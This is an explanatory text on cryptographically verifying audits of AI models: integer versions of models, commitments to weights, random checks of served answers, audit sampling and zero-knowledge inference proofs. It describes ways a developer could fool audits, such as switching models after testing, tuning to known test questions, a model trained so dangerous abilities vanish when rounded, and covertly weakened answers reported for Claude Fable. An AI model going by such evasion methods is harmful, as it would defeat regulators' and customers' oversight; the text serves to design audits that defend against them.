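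Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran into this problem with FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model wrote a reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg reports that on two sets of WikiText-2 text, the integer model's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

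The team also took 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point inference and checked at each position whether the integer model would have chosen the same token. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of the replies matched at every position. The researchers scored the replies without running the full cryptographic verification. The result is consistent with the 6.8% disagreement rate per token, since if disagreements were independent, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout. An honest developer who served the floating-point model would have failed a check that required every token to match on all 192 replies.

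FlashProve has a looser scoring policy for stored replies, which accepts some tokens that are not the integer model's first choice, within limits that the user sets. Acceptance under this policy does not establish how the text was produced. If the limits are generous, a reply from a different model could pass as long as its tokens score well enough under the committed model. Text from one good model often scores well under another, so a loose check gives the auditor weaker evidence of which model wrote the reply. FlashProve covers an integer version of the model that always picks the top token, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. Even with the strict check, a reply produced with floating-point arithmetic or random sampling may therefore differ from what the proof covers.

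### Ways to close or bound the gap

A developer could prove the floating-point operations exactly. This would add the overhead that *Bits Under ZK-LLM* estimates, and the proof would also have to specify the order of every addition. Solberg notes that current GPU kernels do not fix that order, so the developer would have to switch to slower, reproducible kernels or record the order used in each run.

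The developer could also serve the integer model to its customers, which would remove the gap between the tested and deployed networks but give customers a slightly less accurate model. Solberg wrote software for serving the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared it with an 8-bit floating-point version on the same Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU. For a single request, the integer version was slightly faster, at 27.5 tokens per second against 25.3. With 32 requests at once, it was slower, at 429 tokens per second against 542. The first token also took 39 seconds to arrive instead of 15, which Solberg attributes partly to software that processes long prompts two at a time. If the developer has already tested its floating-point model for safety, those results may not carry over to the integer model.

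Song proposes bounding the deviation instead. The provider keeps serving the model in floating point and records intermediate values. After the reply is finished, the provider proves that randomly chosen steps of the computation are correct up to the rounding error the hardware can cause. Each check starts from the values the GPU used, so errors do not build up across layers. On five models, the method rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplication. But Song's proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 6000D GPU, and Song has not finished proving that this version reveals nothing about the weights.

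At the default settings, the bound also lets a provider get away with incorrect computation for just under half of the total compute, or with just under half of the tokens breaking the sampling rule. Lowering both thresholds to 10% multiplies the number of checks, and roughly the work of proving, by 6.6. Song chose the defaults to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly does not promise to catch small changes to the output. A small change might be all a developer needs to cheat on a safety audit. If the developer replaced the first few tokens of a harmful reply with the beginning of a refusal, the genuine model would probably complete the refusal.

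### A procedure for the auditor

If the weights are public, the auditor can run both the floating-point and integer models and compare them. If the weights are secret, only the developer can run the floating-point model directly, and it has an interest in reporting a small gap. The auditor can still collect replies from the public service and ask the developer to prove which tokens the integer model would have chosen at the same positions. The auditor can then measure how often the tokens agree without relying on the developer's word. If there is no public service, the comparison depends on the developer's honesty or on another safeguard, such as a secure enclave.

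An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Have the developer fix the integer version before anyone chooses the test prompts. Solberg requires a public record of every scale, table and other constant, as well as of the weights, because a developer who could change the tables later could change the model.
2. Run the floating-point model twice on the same prompts, with different numbers of simultaneous requests. This shows how often the original disagrees with itself.
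3. Give both versions the same text and compare their logits. Record how far the top token leads the runner-up and how much the conversion changes that lead.
4. Compare the chosen tokens, and then whole replies, on the kind of text that the audit will use.
5. Compare test scores question by question. Count the questions that only the original gets right and those that only the integer version gets right.
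6. Give both versions harmful requests and count the replies that switch from refusal to compliance and the other way round.

The third step can explain why one model suffers more than another. On a sample of MMLU questions, Solberg found that the best answer's logit typically led the second-best by 8.3 in Qwen2.5-32B but by only 5.6 and 5.8 in the two Qwen3 models. The conversion changed the lead by about 2 in all three. The same error therefore flipped more answers in the Qwen3 models. (Solberg measured this on earlier integer versions of the Qwen3 models, with less precise keys.)

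The fifth step matters because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points lower after conversion. The original solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed, so the outcome changed on 85 of the 1,319 problems (6.4%). The style of the answers shifted even more, with the integer version beginning 527 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original.

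The auditor should then require that the gap be smaller than the margin by which the model passes. The medical exam, for example, allows at most 5% errors. The original's error rate can exceed the integer version's by at most the share of questions that only the integer version gets right, which was 31 out of 1,319, or about 2.4%, in the GSM8K comparison. If that share were the same on the medical exam, the integer version would need an error rate of at most 2.6%, or no more than 5 wrong answers out of 200, to support a claim about the original. With 7 wrong answers, it would still pass, but the result would apply only to the integer version. The auditor should also add a margin for sampling error, since it measures the gap on a limited number of questions.

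### Rare dangerous behaviour

A gap of this size may be acceptable for an exam, where a few changed answers barely move the score, but it is a much bigger problem for a test that looks for rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in 10,000 harmful prompts, and 99.9% of the integer version's replies are identical to the original's. The replies that differ are ten times as common as the dangerous ones, so the integer version could give no dangerous replies and still show 99.9% agreement. Agreement alone is evidence about the behaviour only if the share of differing replies is well below the rate that the auditor wants to rule out.

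Whether the behaviour survives conversion depends on how much higher the logits of the tokens that start it are than those of the alternatives. If a dangerous reply has a large lead after a certain phrase, rounding is unlikely to change the output. If refusing and complying have nearly equal logits, a small error can change which one the model does. Random sampling makes the problem worse, because unlikely tokens can start a dangerous reply. Sable's integer model never samples a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one, so it cannot produce the rare replies that begin with such a token in the original model.

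Conversion can also bias tests for dangerous knowledge, where a low score means a pass. In Solberg's measurements, the integer versions scored lower than the originals on every exam, so this could make a model look slightly safer than it is. A malicious developer might even train the original so that the dangerous ability disappears when the weights are rounded. Comparing the two versions on ordinary text would probably not reveal this. For such tests, the auditor has good reason to insist that the developer serve the integer version.

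## Committing to the weights and linking them to the service

Once the developer has fixed the integer version of the model, it has to commit to that version, and the regulator needs a way to check that hospitals later get their answers from it. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) present *OATH*, a system for proving that classifiers in use treat groups fairly, and warn of model switching, in which a company shows the auditor one model and uses another for its clients. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. In their example, a vendor gives a model safety training that makes it safer but reduces its performance somewhat, reports the safety results, and then serves the version without that training.

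### Hiding and binding

A commitment protects both sides. It is hiding, so the published value reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so the developer cannot feasibly open it to any other weights. Ana's hashed football prediction had both properties. Audits mostly use hash trees or polynomial commitments.

### Hash trees

A hash tree lets someone check a single weight without seeing all of them, which would be impossible if the developer hashed all its weights into one string. As an example, we can use the weights of the small layer from the beginning, 3, −1, −2 and 1, and a toy hash that turns two numbers a and b into 2a + 3b modulo 101. The developer draws a random number for each weight and hashes the two together, then hashes neighbouring results together until one number, the root, remains.

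| Weight | Random number | Hash of the pair | Hash of two neighbours | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 66 | 26 | 87 |
| −1 | 45 | 32 | | |
| −2 | 8 | 20 | 79 | |
| 1 | 71 | 13 | | |

The developer publishes only the root hash, 87. To open the weight −1, it sends the auditor the weight, its random number 45, the neighbouring hash 66 and the hash of the other half, 79. The auditor computes 2 × (−1) + 3 × 45 = 133, which is 32 modulo 101, then combines 66 and 32 into 26, and 26 and 79 into 87. This matches the published root, and the auditor has not seen the other three weights. A tree over a billion weights has 30 levels, so opening one weight takes about 30 hashes.

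The toy hash is not binding. The developer could claim that the weight was 5, because 5 and the random number 41 also give 32. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different weight and random number that give the same hash.

Hash trees work well when an auditor wants to look at a few entries in a long list. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) builds one over the record of a model's run and opens entries along randomly chosen paths. The paper reports that this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on an image classifier and on the language model Llama-2-7B. But opening an entry shows it to the auditor, which is a problem if the entry is a secret weight.

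### Polynomial commitments

A proof that the model answered an exam question involves all the weights, and the auditor is not allowed to see any of them. If the developer commits to the weights with a hash tree, it has to recompute every hash inside the zero-knowledge proof. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) does this with Poseidon, a hash function suited to such proofs. In the experiments of *Artemis* (2024), proving with recomputed Poseidon hashes still took roughly 3 to 18 times as long as proving without a commitment, and the method did not work for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

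With a polynomial commitment, the developer commits to a polynomial whose coefficients are the four weights, p(x) = 3 − x − 2x² + x³. The auditor then picks a random number, such as 7. The developer replies that p(7) is 241, or 39 modulo 101, and adds a short proof that the committed polynomial has this value at 7. If the developer had committed to a last weight of 2 instead of 1, the value would be 79. Two different polynomials with four coefficients agree at no more than three points, so a random point out of 101 reveals any difference at least 97% of the time, and real systems choose from far more points. A proof system can reduce all the multiplications in a network to a claim about one such value, so the developer doesn't have to hash every weight again inside the proof.

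The short proof can come from KZG, a widely used scheme whose public parameters derive from a secret number. Anyone who knows that number can prove false values. South and colleagues use parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their part of the secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a model's run. Lim and Yong generated their own parameters for their measurements and warn that this would not be secure in real use. An auditor should therefore ask where a developer's parameters came from.

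Other schemes use a hash tree, which needs no secret number. The developer calculates the polynomial at the points 1 to 16, which gives 1, 1, 9, 31 and so on, and builds the tree over these 16 values. Any other set of four weights would give different values in at least 13 of the 16 places, so opening a few random places reveals a mismatch. But anyone who has seen four of the values can calculate all four weights. Solberg warns that Sable, which does not hide the opened values, would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. Song opens the values inside the zero-knowledge proof, where the auditor never sees them, so the commitment keeps the weights hidden however many answers the developer proves.

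### Publishing the commitment

Only the developer has the weights, so it computes the commitment, and it should do so before seeing the test questions. In Song's system, the developer also publishes a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed, because a malformed one might not fix any particular weights. The developer then proves the model's exam score against the commitment. The auditor can sign the commitment, an option Luck and colleagues mention. The regulator can enter the signed commitment, the verdict and the date in a public register, where hospitals can look them up. If the developer distributed the commitment instead, it could give the regulator one value and the hospitals another.

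The weights alone do not determine the model's replies. Song's commitment covers everything in this table except the filters and routers.

| Also to commit to | What the developer could otherwise do with the same weights |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number formats | Skip layers or calculate at lower precision |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens | Feed the model different tokens for the same question |
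| System prompt, the hidden instructions before each conversation | Add an instruction that the model did not have during the exam |
| Sampling rule | Choose less likely tokens |
| Filters and routers | Block an answer, replace it or send the question to another model |

Lim and Yong add the version of the software that runs the model to the commitment. The commitment is hiding, so the developer can keep the system prompt secret. Song leaves filters that are separate models out of the first version of the system and suggests giving them their own commitments.

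### Updates, versions and variants

Any change to the weights produces a new commitment, which the old exam result does not cover. Song reduces the computation needed for smaller updates by committing separately to the settings that change often, such as the system prompt. A developer who edits the prompt recommits to those settings and keeps the commitment to the weights, although the prototype still has to repeat the one-time proof. But a new prompt can change the replies a great deal, and an auditor who cannot see it cannot tell a corrected typo from a new instruction. A cautious regulator would therefore repeat at least part of the exam after every change.

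A developer that offers several models needs a register entry for each. Hospitals must check that a proof refers to the approved commitment, because a proof for a cheaper, untested model can also be valid. A fine-tuned variant, trained further on one hospital's records for example, has different weights and needs its own commitment and exam. When a variant adds a small set of weights to an unchanged base, the developer could reuse the commitment to the base and commit separately to the additions, but the exam would have to test the two together.

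Commitments can also expire. FlashProve's preparation takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the developer has to repeat it, according to Infobae. A new commitment with fresh random numbers looks unrelated to the old one, so the developer should also prove that both contain the same weights. Otherwise, the developer could swap the model at each renewal.

### Checking the answers that customers get

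The developer can attach a proof to every answer, as in *FairProof* (2024), which aims to guarantee that the same model makes every prediction. According to Franzese and colleagues, FairProof needed around four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters. South and colleagues suggest delivering the answer immediately and the proof later. This keeps the service fast, but a doctor may act on an answer before anyone has checked it.

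An auditor can instead ask for proofs of randomly chosen past answers. In *OATH*, each client gives the auditor a commitment to its query, so the company cannot alter the queries it has recorded. The auditor later checks a sample, and the number of proofs barely grows with the number of queries. For a classifier with 42.5 million parameters, the audit took just under ten seconds per query on average, and clients waited about a quarter of a second for an answer.

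The developer has to fix its log of answers before anyone draws the sample. If it could work out the sample in advance, it could keep changing the log until the sample contained only genuine answers. Lim and Yong measured a similar attack on their own system, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2. At that speed, a developer with a 1% chance of drawing a clean sample on each attempt would succeed after about 1.25 seconds on average. Lim and Yong therefore require the random choice to come from the auditor or a public source, and allow the developer only one log per session.

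The log also has to be complete. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting the evidence with network taps, so the auditor does not depend on records that the developer selects.

Customers can also request proofs. South and colleagues let a customer challenge any answer, either at random or because it looks suspicious. The developer must answer before it knows whether a challenge will follow, so it has a reason to use the approved model every time. If customers pay for the proofs, they need a reward for catching a substitution. For example, if a proof costs $2 and the developer uses a different model for 1% of its answers, a customer who challenges at random catches one substitution per 100 challenges on average. The reward must then be at least $200 to cover the cost of the proofs. South and colleagues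 propose a reward of this form, the cost of a proof divided by a probability.

### How many random checks are enough

Suppose the developer answers a share s of all questions with a different model. One random check misses this with probability 1 − s, so k random checks detect it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. If s is 1%, 459 checks detect it with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 99%.

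| Share of answers substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Checking 459 answers is about as informative for a service that gives a hundred million answers as for one that gives a hundred thousand. But if all 459 checks succeed, the auditor knows only that the share of substituted answers is probably below 1%. A developer who substituted one answer in 100,000, for example only those about a particular drug, would have a 99.5% chance of going undetected.

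Sampling each customer's answers separately makes targeted cheating easier to detect. If one hospital accounts for 1% of the traffic and gets only substituted answers, the auditor needs 459 checks across all traffic for a 99% chance of detecting the substitution. One check of that hospital's answers would be enough.

The formula also assumes that checking a substituted answer always exposes it, which is not true of systems that prove only part of each run. Lim and Yong split Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and always prove the two that handle the input and output, plus three chosen at random from the rest. If only one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, the proof has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of covering it. If 1% of answers each contained one wrong chunk, the auditor would need about 24,700 checks for a 99% chance of detection. Running a cheaper model should make nearly every chunk wrong, so the three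 random chunks would usually expose the substitution.

### Where the link can fail

As the FlashProve test showed, an honest developer who serves the floating-point model may be unable to prove its stored answers. Random sampling also weakens the proof. The committed model could write almost any text by chance, so proving that it could have written the stored answer shows little unless something fixes the random choices. Song derives them from a committed key and two fresh random numbers, one from the client and one from the developer. The client's number also stops the developer from reusing an old answer and its proof. But the developer could try many values of its own number and keep the reply it likes best, and Song does not claim to prevent this.

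Even a proof that matches the stored answer exactly shows only that the developer has a model with the committed weights that can give this answer, as South and colleagues acknowledge. A different model may have run at the time. If the approved model is deterministic, the hospital has lost nothing, since it received the text that model would have written. But which model ran still matters if the regulator also wants to know whether patients' data went through another one.

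Software around the model can also break the link. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how such software covertly weakened some of the answers that users got from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic changed the system after public criticism. Questions about frontier language-model development that trigger a classifier now visibly go to another model, Opus 4.8. A commitment to Fable's weights would not have covered the classifier. A customer can detect rewritten answers by checking the proof against the exact text it received, but blocked questions are harder to check. Song's system accepts an empty reply if a published policy code indicates that an outside classifier blocked the request, but it does not prove that the classifier worked properly. The regulator should therefore run the exam with the same filters that the service uses and count how many questions they block.

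The commitment may come from a party that nobody checked. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". If the company that serves the model also controls the register, it can enter a cheaper model's commitment under the approved model's name, and every later proof will still be valid. If the weights are public, an outsider who has the random numbers used in the commitment could recompute it. If they are secret, a hospital has to rely on the auditor's signature and on what the developer has proved about that exact commitment. Customers of the big AI services cannot yet make such checks with FlashProve. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

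## Choosing the test data and the sample size

Once the commitment is public, the developer cannot swap the model. The auditor still has to choose which questions to test it on and how many, and these choices determine how much the auditor can infer from the exam score about the answers hospitals will get later.

### Marking the answers inside the proof

A model passes the medical exam if at most a fraction t of its answers are wrong. To prove that its model passes, the developer has to show that the committed weights produced all 200 answers, and that it marked and counted them correctly. Marking takes some care because a proof system has no built-in test for whether two answers are equal.

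Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 stand for the answers A to D, and d is the model's answer minus the correct one. For each question, the developer supplies a mark m and a helper number u, and the proof system checks two equations:

- m = d × u
- d × (1 − m) = 0

If the model answered correctly, d is 0, and the first equation forces m to be 0. If it answered wrongly, the second equation forces m to be 1, and the developer can always find a u that fits. For example, if the model chose C and the right answer was A, d is 2. With a modulus of 101, the developer uses u = 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. The proof system then adds up the marks and checks that the total lies between 0 and 10. The modulus must be larger than the number of questions, because with a modulus of 101, a model with 101 wrong answers would appear to have none.

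The proof must also include one mark for every question, or the developer could leave out the questions its model got wrong. Every answer must come from the same committed model, or the developer could use a different model for each question.

The simplest way to publish the result is to release the proofs of all the answers and let anyone work out the score. South and colleagues point out that outsiders can then look for problems the audit did not test, such as a face recognition system that is accurate overall but less accurate for some groups. But competitors could use the published answers to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer can instead publish a single proof that all the other proofs are valid and that the score is correct, which reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that computes the score.

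Demographic parity needs one extra step because it compares two fractions. The résumé screener selected 60 of 200 men and 24 of 100 women, and the permitted gap was 5 percentage points. Multiplying the selection rates and the limit by both group sizes removes the fractions. The difference becomes 60 × 100 − 24 × 200 = 1,200 and the limit becomes 0.05 × 200 × 100 = 1,000, so the screener fails. A related measure, equal opportunity, compares selection rates only among people who should have been selected, so the auditor also needs the correct decision for each person.

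A benchmark score is points earned divided by points available, and the audit predicate is that the score reaches some minimum. How hard this is to prove depends on the grading. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model's next token is its answer, so one run per question is enough. HumanEval, a programming test, has the model write code, which the grader then runs. According to South and colleagues, if the developer wants to keep the code secret, the proof has to cover every token in the right order and running the code. *zkLLMPoT* handles a simpler case, in which the public part of the statement contains the test sequences and a single claimed number.

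### A correct proof about questions the developer knew

Soundness applies only to the exact statement that the developer proves, and that statement names 200 particular questions. A developer who knows the questions before committing to its model can get a high score with a model that answers other medical questions badly, and the proof will still be valid.

In July 2026, Luck and colleagues produced a model that an audit could certify as more than 99% accurate on the audit data, but that scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution (all the cases that the auditor could draw, each as often as it occurs). They also produced models with almost no fairness gap between groups on the audit data and close to the largest possible gap on other data. In some experiments, the developer knew only a small part of the audit data. An additional proof that the developer followed its declared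 training procedure would not have exposed these models, and common statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not either.

Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. The evidence on neural networks is preliminary and shows a smaller difference. In ten runs on employment data, the networks averaged 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on other data. An auditor who required 85% would have passed a network with the average audit score.

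Luck and colleagues also examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six of them at least partly exposed. Three of the six do not say clearly when the developer sees the test data but suggest using public datasets. The other three rely on data that the developer supplies, and one of these is a scheme for certifying that training protected people's privacy. The three schemes that were not exposed were FairProof, OATH and the system in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, where the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test. The researchers stress that they did not break the cryptography in any of these schemes.

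The regulator's public medical exam has the same weakness. Its questions were available to the developer long before the commitment.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

Luck and colleagues propose a protocol that fixes the order of events:

1. The developer commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n questions at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model meets the pass mark on these questions.

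The developer cannot adapt the model to questions that the auditor has not yet drawn. The model's error rate on the sample can then differ from its true error rate, the one over the whole distribution, only by chance. To allow for this, the protocol uses a margin δ and three conditions:

- A model deserves to pass if its true error rate is at most t.
- The proof checks that its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ.
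- A pass guarantees that its true error rate is at most t + 2δ.

The guarantee can fail in two ways, and both require an unusual sample. For a model with a true error rate of at most t to fail, its sample error has to exceed the true rate by more than δ. For a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ to pass, its sample error has to fall short of the true rate by more than δ. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the probability of a difference of δ or more at no more than 2e^(−2nδ²), so this bound covers both mistakes. (A cheating developer also has the negligible chance of fooling the proof system itself.)

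With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, the exponent is 2 × 10,000 × 0.02² = 8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.00067. With 40,000 questions and δ = 0.01, the exponent is 2 × 40,000 × 0.01², which is also 8. In both cases, the probability of each mistake is below 0.1%. The table applies the formula to the medical exam, where t is 5%.

| Questions | δ | Pass mark on the sample | True error rate that a pass guarantees | Bound on each mistake |
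|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 19% | at most 33% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | at most 9% | 0.07% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | at most 7% | 0.07% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The protocol does not guarantee whether a model with a true error rate between t and t + 2δ will pass or fail.

The formula works for any error rate, which makes it pessimistic when errors are uncommon. Suppose the regulator keeps its 200 questions and its limit of ten wrong answers but draws the questions after the commitment, and wants at most a 1% chance of passing a bad model. By the formula, a pass then rules out true error rates above about 16.5%. An exact binomial calculation rules out rates above about 10%. An auditor therefore needs fewer questions with the exact calculation, but even then, passing this 200-question test does not establish that the error rate is at most 5%.

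Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad model will pass. If each audit has a 1% chance of passing a bad model, a developer who submits 20 bad models has up to an 18% chance of getting at least one through. The agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts, or the auditor should demand a smaller chance of error in each audit.

Fairness audits need more data because both groups' acceptance rates are uncertain. For demographic parity, Luck and colleagues set the pass mark at t + 2δ and the guarantee at t + 4δ. The bound becomes 4e^(−2nδ²), where n is the size of the smaller group. With t = 5 percentage points, δ = 0.02 and 10,000 people in the smaller group, a screener passes if the gap in the sample is at most 9 points, and a pass guarantees a true gap of at most 13. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of all applicants, the auditor has to draw about 100,000 applicants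 or sample the groups separately. The earlier test of 200 men and 100 women was much too small, because a screener with identical true acceptance rates for both groups would show a gap of 6 points or more in about a quarter of such samples.

### Rare failures

The formula is of little use for failures rarer than one in a thousand. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence, an auditor would have to set t to zero and δ to 0.0005, and would need 10.6 million samples.

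The auditor needs far fewer samples if the test allows no failures. By the same calculation as for substituted answers, about 4,600 independent samples without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% at 99% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 46,000.

If the auditor requires a sample with no failures, good models will often fail the audit. A model that fails 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 10% chance of passing 4,600 samples without a failure. Even a model that fails 0.01% of the time passes only about 63% of audits. The auditor can allow one failure instead, which raises the required sample size to about 6,600.

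The result also depends on where the prompts come from. A 0.1% compliance rate on harmful requests drawn from a regulator's collection is little help in predicting whether someone could get the model to comply by repeatedly rephrasing a request. A larger sample would not fix this, because such a person does not choose prompts at random.

### Systems that certify scores and fairness

The table gives model sizes and times for several systems that prove properties of this kind. The times come from the team that built each system, except FairProof's, which comes from Franzese and colleagues, who built a competing system.

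| System | What the developer proves | Model size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable evaluations (South and colleagues, 2024) | Score on a chosen test set | Image classifier, 19,800 parameters | 3.1 seconds per answer |
| | | nanoGPT language model, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token |
| *FairProof* (2024) | Fairness of a single decision | 130 parameters | 236 seconds per decision |
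| OATH (Franzese and colleagues, 2024) | Group fairness on customers' queries | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per query, averaged |
| FairZK (2025) | Limit on unfairness, from the weights | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds, once |

In the first system, proving time grows with the sample size. At 3.1 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 answers from the image classifier take about nine hours. At 2,781 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 one-token answers from nanoGPT take 322 days on one machine, although the developer can spread the work over many. Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. South and colleagues also tested part of an image generator with about four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, and one proof took only 142 seconds because each run needs far fewer operations.

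*FairProof* needs no test set. When an applicant gets a decision, the developer also provides a number ε and proves that anyone whose other details lie within a distance ε of the applicant's would have received the same decision, whatever their sex or ethnicity. This ε is a cautious estimate, which takes less computation than the exact value, so the true value may be larger. For a dataset of German credit records, *FairProof* reports a time of about 1.17 minutes per applicant on an Intel i9 processor, without parallel computation, and a certificate size of 43.5 kilobytes. Because there is no audit data, the developer has nothing to learn in advance. But as Luck and colleagues note, the system gives no assurance before the model is in use.

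OATH checks fairness twice, on a calibration dataset before launch and then on queries from real customers. If the developer chooses the calibration data, only the first check has the weakness described above. OATH's security assumes that the company, its customers and the auditor do not collude. A company that invented customers could even out its acceptance rates. The average of 9.7 seconds probably includes many queries that nobody checked, since Franzese and colleagues estimate that an existing proof system would need around nine minutes to prove a single answer from ResNet-101, an image classifier of roughly this size.

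In *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the developer proves a limit on the model's unfairness without running it on anyone's data. The proof uses only the weights and population statistics that a census office could publish, such as each group's average income and how far individuals may be from the average. It involves the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the small layer with weights 3, −1, −2 and 1, the spectral norm is about 3.86, so two applicants whose inputs are 1 apart get outputs at most 3.86 apart. ReLU never increases the distance. Such quantities limit how differently the network can treat two groups whose averages are known.

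This approach avoids the need for thousands of separate proofs. Zhang and colleagues, a competing team, estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, to certify a network with only 62,000 parameters, because it would have to prove about 7,600 answers. But their own system covers only fully connected networks that make yes-or-no decisions, not language models. Its certificate holds only if the statistics describe the people who apply. It cannot certify accuracy, because the weights alone do not show which answers are correct.

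### Where fresh questions come from

An auditor who wants to certify accuracy needs new questions for each audit, because the developer sees all of them. If one doctor can write and check 20 good exam questions a day, 10,000 questions take 500 working days. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses known public datasets or reuses test data that the developer has largely seen.

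The regulator could build a large bank of questions and draw from it. A bank of 100,000 questions would last for ten audits of 10,000 each. The regulator could not reuse a question, even for a different developer, because developers could exchange them. Alternatively, multiparty computation can keep the questions hidden during the audit, so the regulator can reuse them.

The auditor can also use real customer queries, which keep arriving while the model is in use and come from the situation the auditor cares about. This works for demographic parity, but accuracy is harder to check this way, because nobody knows the right answer to a hospital's question when the hospital asks it. The auditor also learns about a problem only after the model has affected people. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* places accuracy and fairness tests between training and launch, and live monitoring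 after launch. A regulator could require both.

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to choose the population it will represent. For the résumé screener, last year's applications may be a reasonable choice. For the medical model, questions from past exams are easy to mark, but doctors ask about patients with several illnesses and incomplete records. A guarantee of at most 9% errors on exam-style questions does not apply to doctors' questions.

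The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the regulator produces 10,000 questions by changing the names and numbers in 500 templates. If a model tends to get all 20 versions of a template right or all of them wrong, the exam gives little more information than 500 independent questions would, and δ for the same level of certainty rises from 2 to about 9 percentage points. The auditor should therefore calculate the sample size in templates.

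## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Once the auditor has drawn the questions, the developer has to prove the model's answer to each of them. For one question, the work goes as follows:

1. The developer runs the integer version of the model on the question.
2. It records the values that pass between the layers, along with helper values such as the quotients and remainders from rounding.
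3. It commits to this record, as it did to the weights before the audit.
4. It proves that each layer's outputs follow from the layer's inputs and the weights. The proof uses random numbers that the developer could not predict when it made the commitments.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitments, the question and the answer.

For a text of 16,384 tokens and the model Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers in the record, too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or its host computer. Sable therefore goes through the model twice and recalculates values instead of storing them, so it never holds more than one layer's record at a time.

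### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where, row by row, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The auditor picks a random vector r, say (2, 3), and multiplies it by B, then the result by A, and separately by C:

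- Br = (5 × 2 + 6 × 3, 7 × 2 + 8 × 3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1 × 28 + 2 × 38, 3 × 28 + 4 × 38) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (19 × 2 + 22 × 3, 43 × 2 + 50 × 3) = (104, 236)

The results match. If the developer had entered 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (104, 239).

Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, a set of course slides on such proofs, credits this check on matrix multiplication to Freivalds (1979). Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, while the check uses three matrix-vector products, which take about 3.1 million.

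The auditor has to pick r after the developer has fixed C. A developer who knew that r would be (2, 3) could enter 46 and 48 in the bottom row, because 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 is also 236. Otherwise, a wrong C would pass only by luck. The wrong 51 shifts the second result by the second entry of r, so with arithmetic modulo 101 the auditor would miss it only if that entry were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Real systems draw the entries of r from far more numbers, so the chance is much smaller.

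The auditor needs all three matrices, but one of them usually contains the secret weights, and the other two contain activations that could reveal the weights.

### The sum-check protocol

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) adapted the sum-check protocol, an older method, to matrix products. The adapted protocol reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about one number computed from each.

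To begin, both sides write each matrix as a formula in its row number x and column number y, counting from 0. The matrices above become:

- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

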